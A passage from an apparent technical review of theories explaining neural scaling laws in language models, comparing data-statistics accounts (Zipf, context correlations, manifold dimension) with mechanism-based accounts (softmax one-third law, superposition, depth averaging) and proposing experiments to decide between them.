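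Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in that slope at 0.2 or more, so a could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. At the low end, a model with ten times as many parameters has a reducible loss 9 per cent lower, and at the high end 64 per cent lower. This range is so wide that the test could hardly have failed. They also tried the grouping method on a network trained on the mixed parities, where they knew the true slope was −1.4. The method gave about −1.1, which corresponds to an a of 0.1 instead of 0.4.

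The idea of separate skills is also hard to confirm in language models. The loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills, but they acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation.

A stricter test is to predict the scaling exponents from statistics of the text itself. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives power-law scaling from Zipf's law through two other regularities: the number of different words in a text and part of its total information content both grow as powers of its length. Earlier work had used a compression program to estimate the second exponent at about 0.8. Assuming the two exponents are equal gives a = 0.25, and Michaud and colleagues' formulas then give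 scaling exponents of 0.25 for parameters and 0.2 for data. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.076 and 0.095. Leaving out the irreducible loss, as their fits did, can more than halve an exponent, so the prediction for data may be closer than it looks, but the prediction for parameters is too high by a factor of more than three.

One possible reason is that skills differ in how much they matter. Zhao and Ren let a skill's frequency fall as k^−z and its total contribution to the loss fall as k^−c, which gives a data exponent of (c − 1)/z. If c and z are both 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, as before. If rare skills matter more whenever a prediction needs them, c might be 1.1 with z unchanged, and the exponent drops to 0.08. The extra parameter makes the theory more realistic but also easier to fit to any curve, unless someone measures c separately.

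Word frequencies do give the right curve for a much simpler predictor. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a layer of limited width. They used Zipf's law alone to derive how the loss falls as width increases, and the result closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. Zipf's law can therefore produce power-law scaling in a model with limited capacity, but large language models use far more than the previous token.

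### Kernels and manifolds

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) describes two other accounts, both from regression, where a model learns a smooth function instead of a list of skills.

The first uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are to the model. Very wide networks can behave like linear models with a fixed kernel. The kernel breaks the data into independent patterns of variation, each with a strength called an eigenvalue. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^−(1+a). Each training example supplies one equation, so D examples let the model learn roughly the D strongest patterns. The loss from the others is proportional to D^−a, by the same sum as before. With N parameters the model can represent about N patterns, so the exponent for parameters is also a. In this account, how quickly the eigenvalues shrink determines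 the exponent. With a = 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as much data, compared with eight times in the skill-frequency account.

The second account is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that realistic inputs vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. A photograph may contain thousands of numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like static. The realistic combinations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, whose number of dimensions, d, is smaller than the count of raw numbers.

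If the network divides this surface into N small cells and fits a straight-line approximation in each, the width s of a cell is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line fit to a smooth curve is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent is 0.5 in 8 dimensions and 0.1 in 40. The power law comes from the relation between the number of cells and their width, and the data determine its exponent through d. It doesn't require any frequency in the data to follow a power law.

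The two accounts are compatible. Bahri and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface must shrink at least as fast as i^−(1+t/d), where t is how many times the kernel can be differentiated. If they shrink at exactly that rate, then a is t/d, and the number of dimensions again determines the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs. The exponents were close to 4/d, which is good evidence for the theory because the experimenters controlled d. For language models, they measured a dimension of at least 90 from the activations of a GPT-type model, which makes 4/d at most 0.044, below the known exponent of about 0.076. This result doesn't refute the theory, which predicts only that the exponent should be at least 4/d, since a function with a simple structure is easier to approximate. But a bound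 that allows any exponent above 0.044 does little to explain why it is 0.076.

On real images, Bahri and colleagues also found the relation with dimension less clear, but another of their results supports the general idea. Merging the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones did not visibly change the exponent for data, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. The exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels.

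Some researchers use the formula in reverse, inferring the dimension of the data from a fitted exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) does this with an exponent for data of about 0.54, which would give a d of about 7.4 if the numerator is 4. This is reasonable if one already accepts the theory, but it can't test the theory, since any exponent would imply some dimension.

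### Context that grows with the data

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of text and used them to calculate the data-scaling exponent. The first is the conditional entropy H_n, the lowest average loss any model could reach when predicting a token from the n tokens before it. H_n falls as n grows because longer contexts make prediction easier, and they assume that the gap between H_n and its limit shrinks as n^−g. The second is the correlation between tokens n places apart, which they assume falls as n^−b.

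A model learns from a finite sample, so chance can hide a weak correlation. Suppose two particular tokens would appear ten places apart once in every 10,000 positions if they were unrelated, but actually do so 10 per cent more often. In a million tokens, the expected number of such pairs is then 110 instead of 100. The count varies randomly by about 10, so the excess is barely detectable. In 100 million tokens, the expected number is 11,000 instead of 10,000, and the random variation is only about 100.

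As a share of the text, this sampling noise falls as D^−1/2, where D is now the number of training tokens. Leaving out constants, the model can detect correlations at distance n only if

n^−b > D^−1/2, or equivalently n < D^(1/(2b)).

The longest context the model can use is therefore D^(1/(2b)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at that context length. Substituting this length for n in n^−g gives a reducible loss that falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

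The derivation depends on fast learning within the context. If the error from using nearby tokens badly falls as D^−δ, the loss follows whichever of the two terms falls more slowly, so its exponent is the smaller of δ and g/(2b). Cagnetta and colleagues expect δ to limit shallow networks and kernel methods, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n and these methods learn them too slowly.

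### Measuring the two exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues used TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They split both into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192.

To find b, they counted how often each pair of tokens occurred n places apart and subtracted the frequency expected if the two were independent. This gives an 8,192 by 8,192 table for each distance. They summarised each table by its largest singular value, which measures the strongest correlation in it, and fitted a power law to how that value fell with distance. In TinyStories, one power law held up to about 200 tokens. In WikiText, the decay had two stages, and they used the first, up to 32 tokens, because the usable context in their experiments fell within it.

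They could not find g by counting. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are about 550 billion possible contexts of length three, and most never occur in the data. So they trained language models and recorded the loss separately for each context length. This loss cannot be lower than H_n, and for short contexts it stopped falling as they added data, which suggests it was close to H_n. They fitted g to that part of the curve. Several kinds of model gave consistent curves, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and a method that looks up matching sequences in the training text.

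Finally, they trained separate models on different amounts of text and, for each amount, took the lowest loss across several maximum context lengths. The observed exponents in the table are 95 per cent intervals for the slope of the resulting curve of loss against amount of text, fitted to its first few points.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy decay, g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
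| Correlation decay, b | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, g/(2b) | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) |
| Observed, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, most points fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

For TinyStories, the formula implies that ten times as much data lengthens the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and cuts the reducible loss by 35 per cent. The formula's predictions agree closely with the measurements for both collections, and it correctly predicts a steeper curve for TinyStories. For TinyStories, the agreement weakens as larger training sets are included in the fit, until the two intervals barely overlap. This may be because the usable context is approaching the maximum the model allows, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail.

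The fits for g and for the observed exponent both use the total loss, without subtracting its irreducible part E. If E is well above zero, both slopes are too shallow. They can still be compared, because at a given loss L both shrink by the same factor, (L − E)/L, but extrapolating either one to much lower losses is unsafe.

### Why this counts for more than a fitted curve

Finding a power law in the text would only weakly support these accounts, since Barkeshli and colleagues obtained power-law scaling from data that contain no power laws. But Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no exponent left to adjust once g and b are measured, so the learning curve could easily have contradicted it.

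A rough calculation shows how easily a wrong theory could pass this test. Suppose its predictions were equally likely to land anywhere between 0.07 and 0.35, where most of Hestness and colleagues' exponents lay, with the same margins of error as in the table. The predicted interval would overlap the one observed for the first five points about 16 per cent of the time for TinyStories and 26 per cent for WikiText. If the two predictions were independent, both would overlap about 4 per cent of the time. But they come from one formula and similar values of g and b, so the real figure is probably between 4 and 16 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a fitted exponent.

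Even without fitted parameters, Cagnetta and colleagues had to choose which stage of WikiText's correlations to use and how many points to include in each fit. They gave reasons for these choices, but made them with the learning curves available. The predicted and observed exponents also share some data, since the model used to measure g is also a point on the learning curve. The overlap is limited, because b comes from counting alone and g describes how one model's loss varies with context length, while the observed exponent describes how the loss varies between models trained on different amounts of text.

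The wrong mechanism could still produce the correct exponent, so evidence about the usable context itself is important. If context lengths n differ only in how much data the model needs before it can use them, their loss curves should collapse onto one curve after rescaling. Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied each loss by n^g and divided each amount of data by n^(2b). For GPT-2-style models, the curves collapsed on both collections, and on TinyStories the collapse got visibly worse when they moved b outside its measured range.

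A LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves collapsed best with b between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall loss was consistent with the original prediction of 0.185, so the same value of b does not explain both results. Cagnetta and colleagues say the difference may come from the architecture or the limited range of data, but they leave the question open.

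They also checked the assumption of fast learning. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they looked only at training sets at least ten times larger than the model needed to detect the relevant correlations. Any further improvement should come from better use of tokens whose correlations the model can already detect. The loss approached its limit faster than D^−0.185 at every context length, as the theory requires. This check covers one model on TinyStories, and it depends on their estimate of each limit, which they chose to give the straightest line.

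### Larger models and longer contexts

The experiments used models with roughly 98 million to 600 million parameters, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. Current language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also studied only the case in which the amount of data limits performance, so they made the models large enough for the amount of text and usually trained for 8 to 20 passes through it. The theory therefore gives no exponent for the number of parameters, and it may not apply to a model that is trained for a single pass over its data and limited partly by its size.

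Some evidence suggests that the entropy part of the theory extends to long contexts. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used four pretrained models to measure how much the loss drops each time the context doubles, in books and scientific papers of up to about 131,000 tokens. If H_n approaches its limit as n^−g, this drop should also shrink as n^−g, and the unknown limit cancels because the drop is a difference between two losses. The measured drop followed a power law with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38, similar to the values of g from TinyStories and WikiText.

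No comparable result exists for the correlations. With b = 0.88, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take about 3,300 times as much data. A large model may need less. Induction heads, for example, copy from earlier text wherever the match occurs, so a model with them may not have to detect the correlations at each distance separately. Cagnetta and colleagues mention a related case in which convolutional networks learned artificial hierarchical data more efficiently than the theory allows because they apply the same operation at every position.

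WikiText can be used to test this because its correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. The slope of the learning curve should change once the usable context passes that distance, and the new decay rate should predict the new slope.

Computer code would be another good test. Lufkin and colleagues found that the gain from doubling the context stays flat up to about 1,000 bytes in code, while in Lean proofs it rises to a peak at a few hundred bytes and then falls. Neither follows a single power law. If the usable context also limits learning in code, the loss should not follow a single power law as the training data grow, unless the correlations in code deviate from a power law in a way that compensates.

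## Power-law scaling that needs no power law in the data

A second family of accounts derives power-law scaling from how networks represent information and how they train. In these accounts, the exponent depends little or not at all on the statistics of the text. They became more plausible once researchers obtained power-law scaling from data that contain no power law.

### Walks on a random graph

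Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Their main graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges placed at random, so a node had 13 neighbours on average. A walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, with each equally likely. The nodes it visits form a sequence of tokens, and the transformer has to predict the next one.

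This setup removes the regularities that the data-based accounts depend on. The nodes appear about equally often, unlike words under Zipf's law. Correlations between tokens fade exponentially with distance, and nothing before the current node helps predict the next one. The test loss still followed a power law plus a constant, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Fitting an exponential plus a constant, which has the same number of adjustable values, gave a squared error about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

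Chance errors in a finite sample can make the loss follow a power law in the amount of training data, even when the data contain no power law. A simple program could learn the walk by counting how often each node follows each other node. After D tokens, its estimated probabilities would be off by an amount proportional to 1/√D. The reducible loss grows with the square of that error, so it would fall as 1/D, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. It is harder to explain why the transformers' exponent was 0.75 instead, and why the loss also followed a power law in the number of parameters. The experiment shows both results but does not derive them.

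The exponents also changed with the graph. They were 0.67 for parameters and 0.68 for data on a smaller graph with about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges. Barkeshli and colleagues then tried a graph that does contain a power law, in which a few nodes have very many neighbours. The results were similar, though the fit for parameters was slightly worse.

Power-law scaling therefore does not require a power law in the data. But text does contain power laws, and these could still cause the scaling of language models.

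### From word pairs to real text

To move from graphs to language, Barkeshli and colleagues trained similar two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic texts. The simplest came from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it, with probabilities based on counts of token pairs in educational web pages. Generating text this way is also a random walk, on a graph with about 50,000 nodes and 33 million weighted edges. The next texts came from small transformers trained on the same web pages, and the last was the web text itself. The entropy in the table roughly estimates the irreducible loss, which falls as earlier tokens become more useful for prediction.

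| Training text | Entropy | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for parameters roughly halves, and nearly all of that drop occurs in the first step, when the text begins to depend on more than the previous token. The exponent for data barely changes. Text from a four-layer transformer gives nearly the same results as text from a two-layer one, possibly because a two-layer network cannot capture the difference between them.

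The later, smaller changes in the exponent mean little, because the training method matters more. With a different rule for setting initial weights and learning rates, a longer context and larger batches, the exponent for parameters on real text was 0.35 instead of 0.5. But the first change, from 0.98 to 0.55, is good evidence that this exponent can depend on the data, because only the text changed and the training method stayed the same. This holds even though no power law in the data is needed to produce the exponent.

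### How softmax can produce an exponent of one third

Liu and colleagues do offer a mechanism for how loss changes over training time. Their one-layer toy model learns to copy a fixed network's output probabilities. To solve it, they assume that the model's weights already point in the right direction and only their size has to change. That size sets the scale of the model's scores, B. Doubling B doubles every score and makes the output probabilities more sharply peaked.

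The derivation is easiest to follow when there are two candidate tokens and the target puts nearly all its probability on the higher-scoring one. Let g be the gap between their scores when B = 1, so that the actual gap is Bg. The loss on that input is then ln(1 + e^(−Bg)). With B = 10, an input with g = 1 has a loss of 0.00005, and an input with g = 0.1 has a loss of 0.31. Nearly all the remaining loss therefore comes from inputs where g is not much larger than 1/B.

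If the inputs are varied enough, there will be some with gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Let p be the density of gaps near zero. The average loss is then

L ≈ p ∫ ln(1 + e^(−Bg)) dg = c/B, with c = π²p/12,

where the integral runs over all gaps from zero upwards. Doubling B halves the share of inputs that are still close calls, and so halves the loss.

Gradient descent changes B at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is c/B². Leaving out a constant factor,

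dB/dt = c/B², so B = (3ct)^(1/3) and L = c/(3ct)^(1/3).

The loss falls as t^(−1/3). Each time B doubles, the loss halves, but the slope falls to a quarter of its previous value and B must grow twice as much to double again. Each halving of the loss therefore takes eight times as much training as the one before.

The power law holds only while B is large enough to give peaked outputs but still well below the scale of the target's scores. As B approaches that scale, the loss falls exponentially. It also falls exponentially when the target probabilities are nearly even and the softmax is almost linear.

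When Liu and colleagues calculated the loss and its slope numerically for a very peaked target, the powers of B were 1.15 and 2.26 instead of 1 and 2. These differences largely cancel, so the predicted loss falls as t^(−0.35), close to the one-third law. In actual training from zero weights, the loss followed that law and B grew as t^0.38.

Because the solved model's weights point in the right direction from the start, it always ranks the tokens correctly and never makes a classification error. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, solved a version trained on small random batches, in which the weights must also rotate into place. The loss again falls as t^(−1/3), and so does the error rate, but for a different reason. Without the randomness of the batches, the loss would still follow this law, but errors would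 fall faster than any power law.

### Tests on Pythia and OLMo

This mechanism can operate in a language model only if the probabilities the model has to learn are sufficiently peaked. Liu and colleagues took 1.69 as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Random scores for 32,000 tokens would need a standard deviation of about 6.9 to produce an entropy that low. That standard deviation is above the rough threshold of 4.6 for the one-third law.

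They then measured the loss of Pythia models at 13 points in training, from step 128 to step 143,000, and plotted it against the sum of the learning rates up to each step, since a step with half the learning rate moves the weights half as far. For each model, they left out the earliest points and fitted a power law plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a range of 0.31 to 0.37 for four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. OLMo models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters also had exponents near 1/3.

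After subtracting each model's fitted constant, Liu and colleagues found that the Pythia curves fell on nearly the same line. One straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for 98 per cent of the variation when they used the summed learning rates, compared with 93 per cent when they used the number of steps. This supports the idea that the distance travelled in training matters more than the number of steps.

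The theory fixed the exponent in advance, but every fit included an adjustable constant, and small errors in that constant can greatly change the fitted exponent.

### How the constant changes the exponent

As with the fits to TinyStories and WikiText, leaving out the irreducible loss E makes the measured slope (L − E)/L times the true exponent, where L is the total loss. If the true exponent is 1/3, E = 1.69 and L = 2.4, the reducible loss is about 30 per cent of the total and the measured slope is only 0.099.

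This may be why Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for data was only 0.095. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained a large set of language models, the Chinchilla models, to find the best balance between model size and data. They included a constant in their fit and obtained an exponent of 0.28. Liu and colleagues suggest that omitting the constant made the earlier figure too low. The example above shows that the effect is large enough to explain the difference, but does not prove that it caused all of it. The slope of the total loss would also change along the curve, from 0.17 at a loss of 3.4 to 0.10 at 2.4, so a wide enough range of data should show a bend.

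Overestimating E causes the opposite error. Suppose the true law is L = 1.5 + t^(−0.2), and a researcher subtracts 1.65 instead of 1.5. Between t = 1 and t = 1,000, the remainder falls from 0.85 to 0.10, giving an average exponent of 0.31, which is close to one third, instead of 0.2. The remainder would also curve downwards, but that might be hard to see with only a few noisy points.

The data exponent estimated from the Chinchilla models depends heavily on the fit. The original analysis gave 0.28, while Barkeshli and colleagues obtained 0.37 from the same models using the same type of formula. When they fitted each model size separately, the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.41. An exponent of 1/3 falls within this range, but so do many others. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 12 times as much data at an exponent of 0.28 and about 5 times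 as much at 0.41.

### The same exponent without growing scores

In the solved model, the loss is c/B, so it can fall only if B grows. But when Liu and colleagues added weight decay and used the best learning rate, the loss still fell with the same exponent, about 1/3, even though B almost stopped growing.

The growth of B cannot have caused that curve. Liu and colleagues attribute it to rotation, in which the weights turn towards the right direction while staying about the same size. They suggest that when outputs are peaked, the slope of the loss shrinks as a power law in every direction, not only in the direction that enlarges the scores. This is plausible, but they did not derive the exponent for rotation. The solution by Kühn and colleagues does not provide that derivation, because although it allows the weights to rotate, it has no weight decay, and the part of the weights that points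 in the right direction has to grow without limit.

The experiment also lasted only 1,000 steps, and Liu and colleagues chose the settings so that rotation would dominate. The exponent might drift away from 1/3 in a longer run. Even so, one small network, with the same softmax and loss, produced nearly the same curve in two different ways.

The Pythia models raise the same difficulty. The standard deviation of their output scores at first grew with an exponent near 1/3, as the solved model predicts. It then stopped growing, but the loss continued along the one-third curve. The Pythia models were trained with substantial weight decay, so, based on the toy experiment, the later improvement seemed to come from rotation in the output layer.

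### Moving the cause to attention

Later work by the same group points to the attention heads, where a transformer also uses softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) studied a toy model with two softmaxes, one that selects information in the middle of the network and one that produces the output. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one softmax had to learn a peaked distribution.

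They explain this with a theorem. The derivation of c/B needs close calls but not cross-entropy. It works for any loss that is zero only when the probabilities match the target and that changes smoothly with the probabilities. A softmax in the middle of the network meets these conditions, because the layers after it turn its errors into errors in the output. The score scale of that softmax then grows as t^(1/3), and its contribution to the final loss falls as t^(−1/3).

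In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many attention heads in the later layers had peaked distributions. Late in training, the scores of some heads were still growing at close to the predicted rate, while those of the output layer were not. This could explain the late part of Pythia's curve without rotation, but not the weight-decay result in the earlier toy model, which has no attention heads.

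The group also bypassed the supposed cause, the output softmax. They trained a second model to copy the raw output scores of a trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using squared error. If the softmax alone had caused the slow improvement, the loss should have fallen much faster. The output layer's scores did settle, but those of some attention heads kept growing at roughly the predicted rate, and the loss had a tail with an exponent near 1/3.

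The output softmax was therefore not necessary for the curve in that model. The evidence that attention causes the curve is weaker, because a language model has many heads and some might grow at about this rate by chance. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also did not stop the heads from growing to see whether the loss would change. The fits to Pythia's loss, which had seemed to support a mechanism in the output layer, are equally consistent with one in attention.

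### Width and depth

The one-third law concerns training time, so it does not explain why larger models do better. Two other toy models address size, one through a network's width (the number of values in each hidden state) and the other through its depth (the number of layers).

The explanation of scaling with width starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) trains a toy model to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and then recover them, and uses weight decay to control how many features the model keeps.

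With strong weight decay, the model represented only the most common features, and the loss was the total frequency of the rest, as in the skill-frequency account of Michaud and colleagues. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. If the k-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to k^−z, with z above 1, the loss fell as m^−(z−1).

With weak or negative weight decay, the model represented nearly every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. For two random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The exponent depended on the data only when frequencies fell very steeply, rising towards 2(z − 1) above z = 1.5.

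Changing one setting thus changed which family of accounts fit the toy model. The researchers also found strong superposition in four families of language models, whose losses were consistent with 1/m scaling. This supports the interference account because they tested both for strong superposition inside the models and for the predicted loss curve.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a network might use its depth. Its layers might build increasingly abstract representations, follow a smooth path in small steps, or make similar corrections with partly independent errors. In the third case, averaging over ℓ layers divides the variance of the error by ℓ, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

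Their measurements inside Pythia counted against the first two possibilities. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers changed the hidden states of 99.6 per cent of tokens by similar small amounts, whereas progressive abstraction should let easy tokens finish early. The changes in neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which does not fit a smooth path.

The depth exponent alone would not have shown whether the network was averaging errors or learning a smooth path. In a toy model that had to learn a smooth path, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 only later, so an undertrained smooth network can produce the same curve as a network that averages errors. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that the averaging account also does not explain why the layers are so similar. It cites earlier work on linear attention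 in which a power law in the data determines how loss falls with depth.

### A formula with three terms

Liu and Gore combine the three laws into one formula:

L = c₁/T^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E,

where T is the summed learning rate, m is the width and ℓ is the depth. Data and architecture affect the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, but the exponents are fixed.

The total number of parameters N is roughly 12m²ℓ, so doubling both width and depth multiplies N by eight. It also halves both size terms in the formula, so at a fixed shape these terms fall as N^(−1/3). If N and the amount of data both grow eightfold, computation grows 64-fold and the reducible loss halves, which gives an exponent of 1/6 for computation. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained 0.16 from the Chinchilla models without assuming this formula.

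Fitting about 200 Chinchilla results with free exponents gave 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width exponent is impressively close to 1. The depth exponent is compatible with 1, but also with quite different values. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the evidence from Pythia is less conclusive. They fitted three constants to only six models. The Farseer models fit the combined law for N, but they cannot be used to test width and depth separately because the two stay in proportion across the family.

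Barkeshli and colleagues' results for two-layer transformers are harder to reconcile with the formula. In one experiment on real text, they varied the width from 64 to 2,048. Most of the parameters were in the table that represents the 50,257 tokens, which grows in proportion to width, so a loss term of c₂/m should give an exponent for parameters of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. They measured 0.35. The formula is meant for large, well-trained models and may not apply to networks with two layers. However, depth alone does not explain the low exponent, because similar networks had an exponent of 0.98 on bigram text, close to what inverse width would predict.

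### Whether exponents move with the data

Changing the data should change the scaling exponent if power laws in the data cause power-law scaling, but not if softmax or superposition causes it.

Liu and colleagues ran this comparison in their one-layer toy model. They gave the target weights a power-law structure, varied its exponent from 0 to 2, and then did the same with the inputs. The loss kept falling as t^(−1/3). Which family of accounts is right in this toy model depends on the softmax, because when they removed it and trained the scores directly with squared error, the data determined how the loss fell. Inputs without a power law made the loss fall exponentially. When the strengths of the input patterns fell as i^(−2), the loss fell roughly as t^(−1/2), as theory predicts for a linear model.

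Kühn and colleagues show how both causes can operate at once. They divided a classification problem into many sub-tasks, with the frequency of the k-th proportional to k^−z. The error on each sub-task eventually falls with an exponent of 1/3, but it starts falling later for rare sub-tasks. The exponent for the total error is the smaller of 1/3 and 1 − 1/z. At z = 1.25 it is 0.2, the same as in the skill-frequency account, so the 1/3 exponent doesn't show in the total error. At z = 2 the skill-frequency account alone would give 0.5, but the softmax limits the exponent to 1/3.

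An exponent that does not depend on the data can differ from one third. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that superposition can give an exponent of about 1 for training time, whatever the statistics of the data. Without superposition, the exponent in their model depended on those statistics.

The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Cagnetta and colleagues used the statistics of TinyStories and WikiText to predict different exponents for the two datasets, and the measured learning curves differed in the same direction. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes it as an empirical observation that fitted exponents depend more on the data than on architectural details. But Pythia and OLMo had similar exponents despite training on different collections of text. Both collections are broad mixtures, so their statistics may not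 differ enough to test the data-based accounts.

### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that the two families describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's output probabilities are fairly even, the softmax is nearly linear, and the data determine the exponent, which is about 0.14 to 0.19. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the exponent rises to 1/3.

This fits their toy models, but it needs a further assumption. When two sources of loss add together, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates. Suppose one falls as t^(−0.185) and the other as t^(−1/3), and both start at 1. By t = 1,000 they are 0.28 and 0.10, so the total curve gets shallower over time. For the one-third law to take over, the slower source has to stop falling or disappear.

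The model's fixed size could be the reason. In the analysis by Kühn and colleagues, a network that can represent only the most common sub-tasks never learns the rest. The unlearned sub-tasks add a constant to the error, and the total error approaches that constant as t^(−1/3). The Pythia fits subtract a constant of this kind. On this view, the exponent is 1/3 within one long training run but could be smaller when researchers increase the model and the data together.

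Part of the disagreement may also come from the fits. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored the irreducible loss. If the reducible loss were 56 per cent of the total, a true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.185, the value predicted for TinyStories. Since the correction applies to the predicted exponent too, the two theories might give the same exponent but explain it differently.

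The true exponent matters for anyone planning a large training run. Halving the part of the reducible loss that depends on training takes 8 times as much training if the exponent is 1/3, and about 59 times as much if it is 0.17. Halving it again raises those totals to 64 times and about 3,500 times.

The two families also suggest different ways to improve. If the exponent comes from the data, researchers could try to raise it by choosing text with different statistics. If it comes from softmax, better text might only lower the whole curve, and making it steeper would require a different architecture or a better optimiser.

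### Experiments that could decide between them

The most useful experiment would train one architecture on several artificial languages whose entropy is known exactly, so that nobody has to fit E. The languages should have equally peaked next-token probabilities but correlations that fade at different rates. The account of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts a different exponent for each language, but the softmax account predicts 1/3 for all of them. Each run would need to be long enough to show whether the exponent changes between early and late training.

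A second experiment would keep the text fixed and remove the softmaxes. The copying experiment on Pythia bypassed only the output softmax. Researchers could also replace softmax attention with linear attention, then train the network to copy a fixed set of output scores. If peaked softmaxes cause the one-third law, that law should disappear. If the data cause the power law, some power law should remain, although its exponent might change because linear attention can alter how well the network uses its context.

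Changing the learning-rate schedule would take fewer resources. Kühn and colleagues calculate that if the learning rate falls as t^(−1/2), the loss will fall as t^(−1/6) and the share of wrong answers as t^(−5/12). The loss then falls more slowly than under a constant learning rate, but the errors fall faster. They confirmed this type of split in simulations of their one-layer model. An account based only on the number of examples seen gives no reason to expect the split. To test for it in a language model, researchers would have to subtract the errors that remain because several next tokens are plausible.

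Measuring the loss separately for common and rare patterns in the text would also help. If the model of sub-tasks is right, the loss on each group should eventually fall with an exponent of 1/3, even when the total loss falls more slowly. If the total falls slowly because the loss on each pattern does, neither group will show a steeper curve.

None of these experiments would show whether growing scores or rotating weights drive the later part of training. To test this, researchers could use a clamp like the one in the grokking experiments. Once a language model had entered the one-third regime, they would fix the score scale of every attention head and of the output layer at its current value, and let the weights change only in direction. If the loss then levelled off, growth would be necessary for further improvement. If the loss continued along the same curve, the solved equation would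 have predicted the right exponent from a mechanism that does not drive this part of training.

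## How alike two mechanisms must be

Suppose researchers froze the size of a language model's scores and its loss kept falling along the same curve. The model would then be improving by rotating its weights, whereas the solved softmax model improves by growing its scores. But the loss might still fall slowly in both models for the same reason, which is that a softmax with peaked outputs produces ever weaker gradients. Whether the two share a mechanism therefore depends on whether the mechanism is defined as growing scores or as weakening gradients.

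No two networks match in every part, so anyone who claims that two systems share a mechanism needs to state the level of detail at which they match. One practical way is to list the changes that should affect both systems in the same way. If peaked softmaxes slow learning, removing them should change the learning curve in both systems. If growing scores lower the loss, freezing the scores should also stop the improvement in both. The second claim is more detailed and easier to refute.

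A claim can also be too coarse to be useful. For example, both systems learn by gradient descent, but so do networks with quite different curves. Simon and colleagues warn against too much detail by comparing a theory of deep learning to a map, which would be useless if it were as large as the world. The best case for toy models comes from physics, where researchers have found a suitable level of detail for some systems and can explain why finer details don't matter.

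### Fluids and magnets near their critical points

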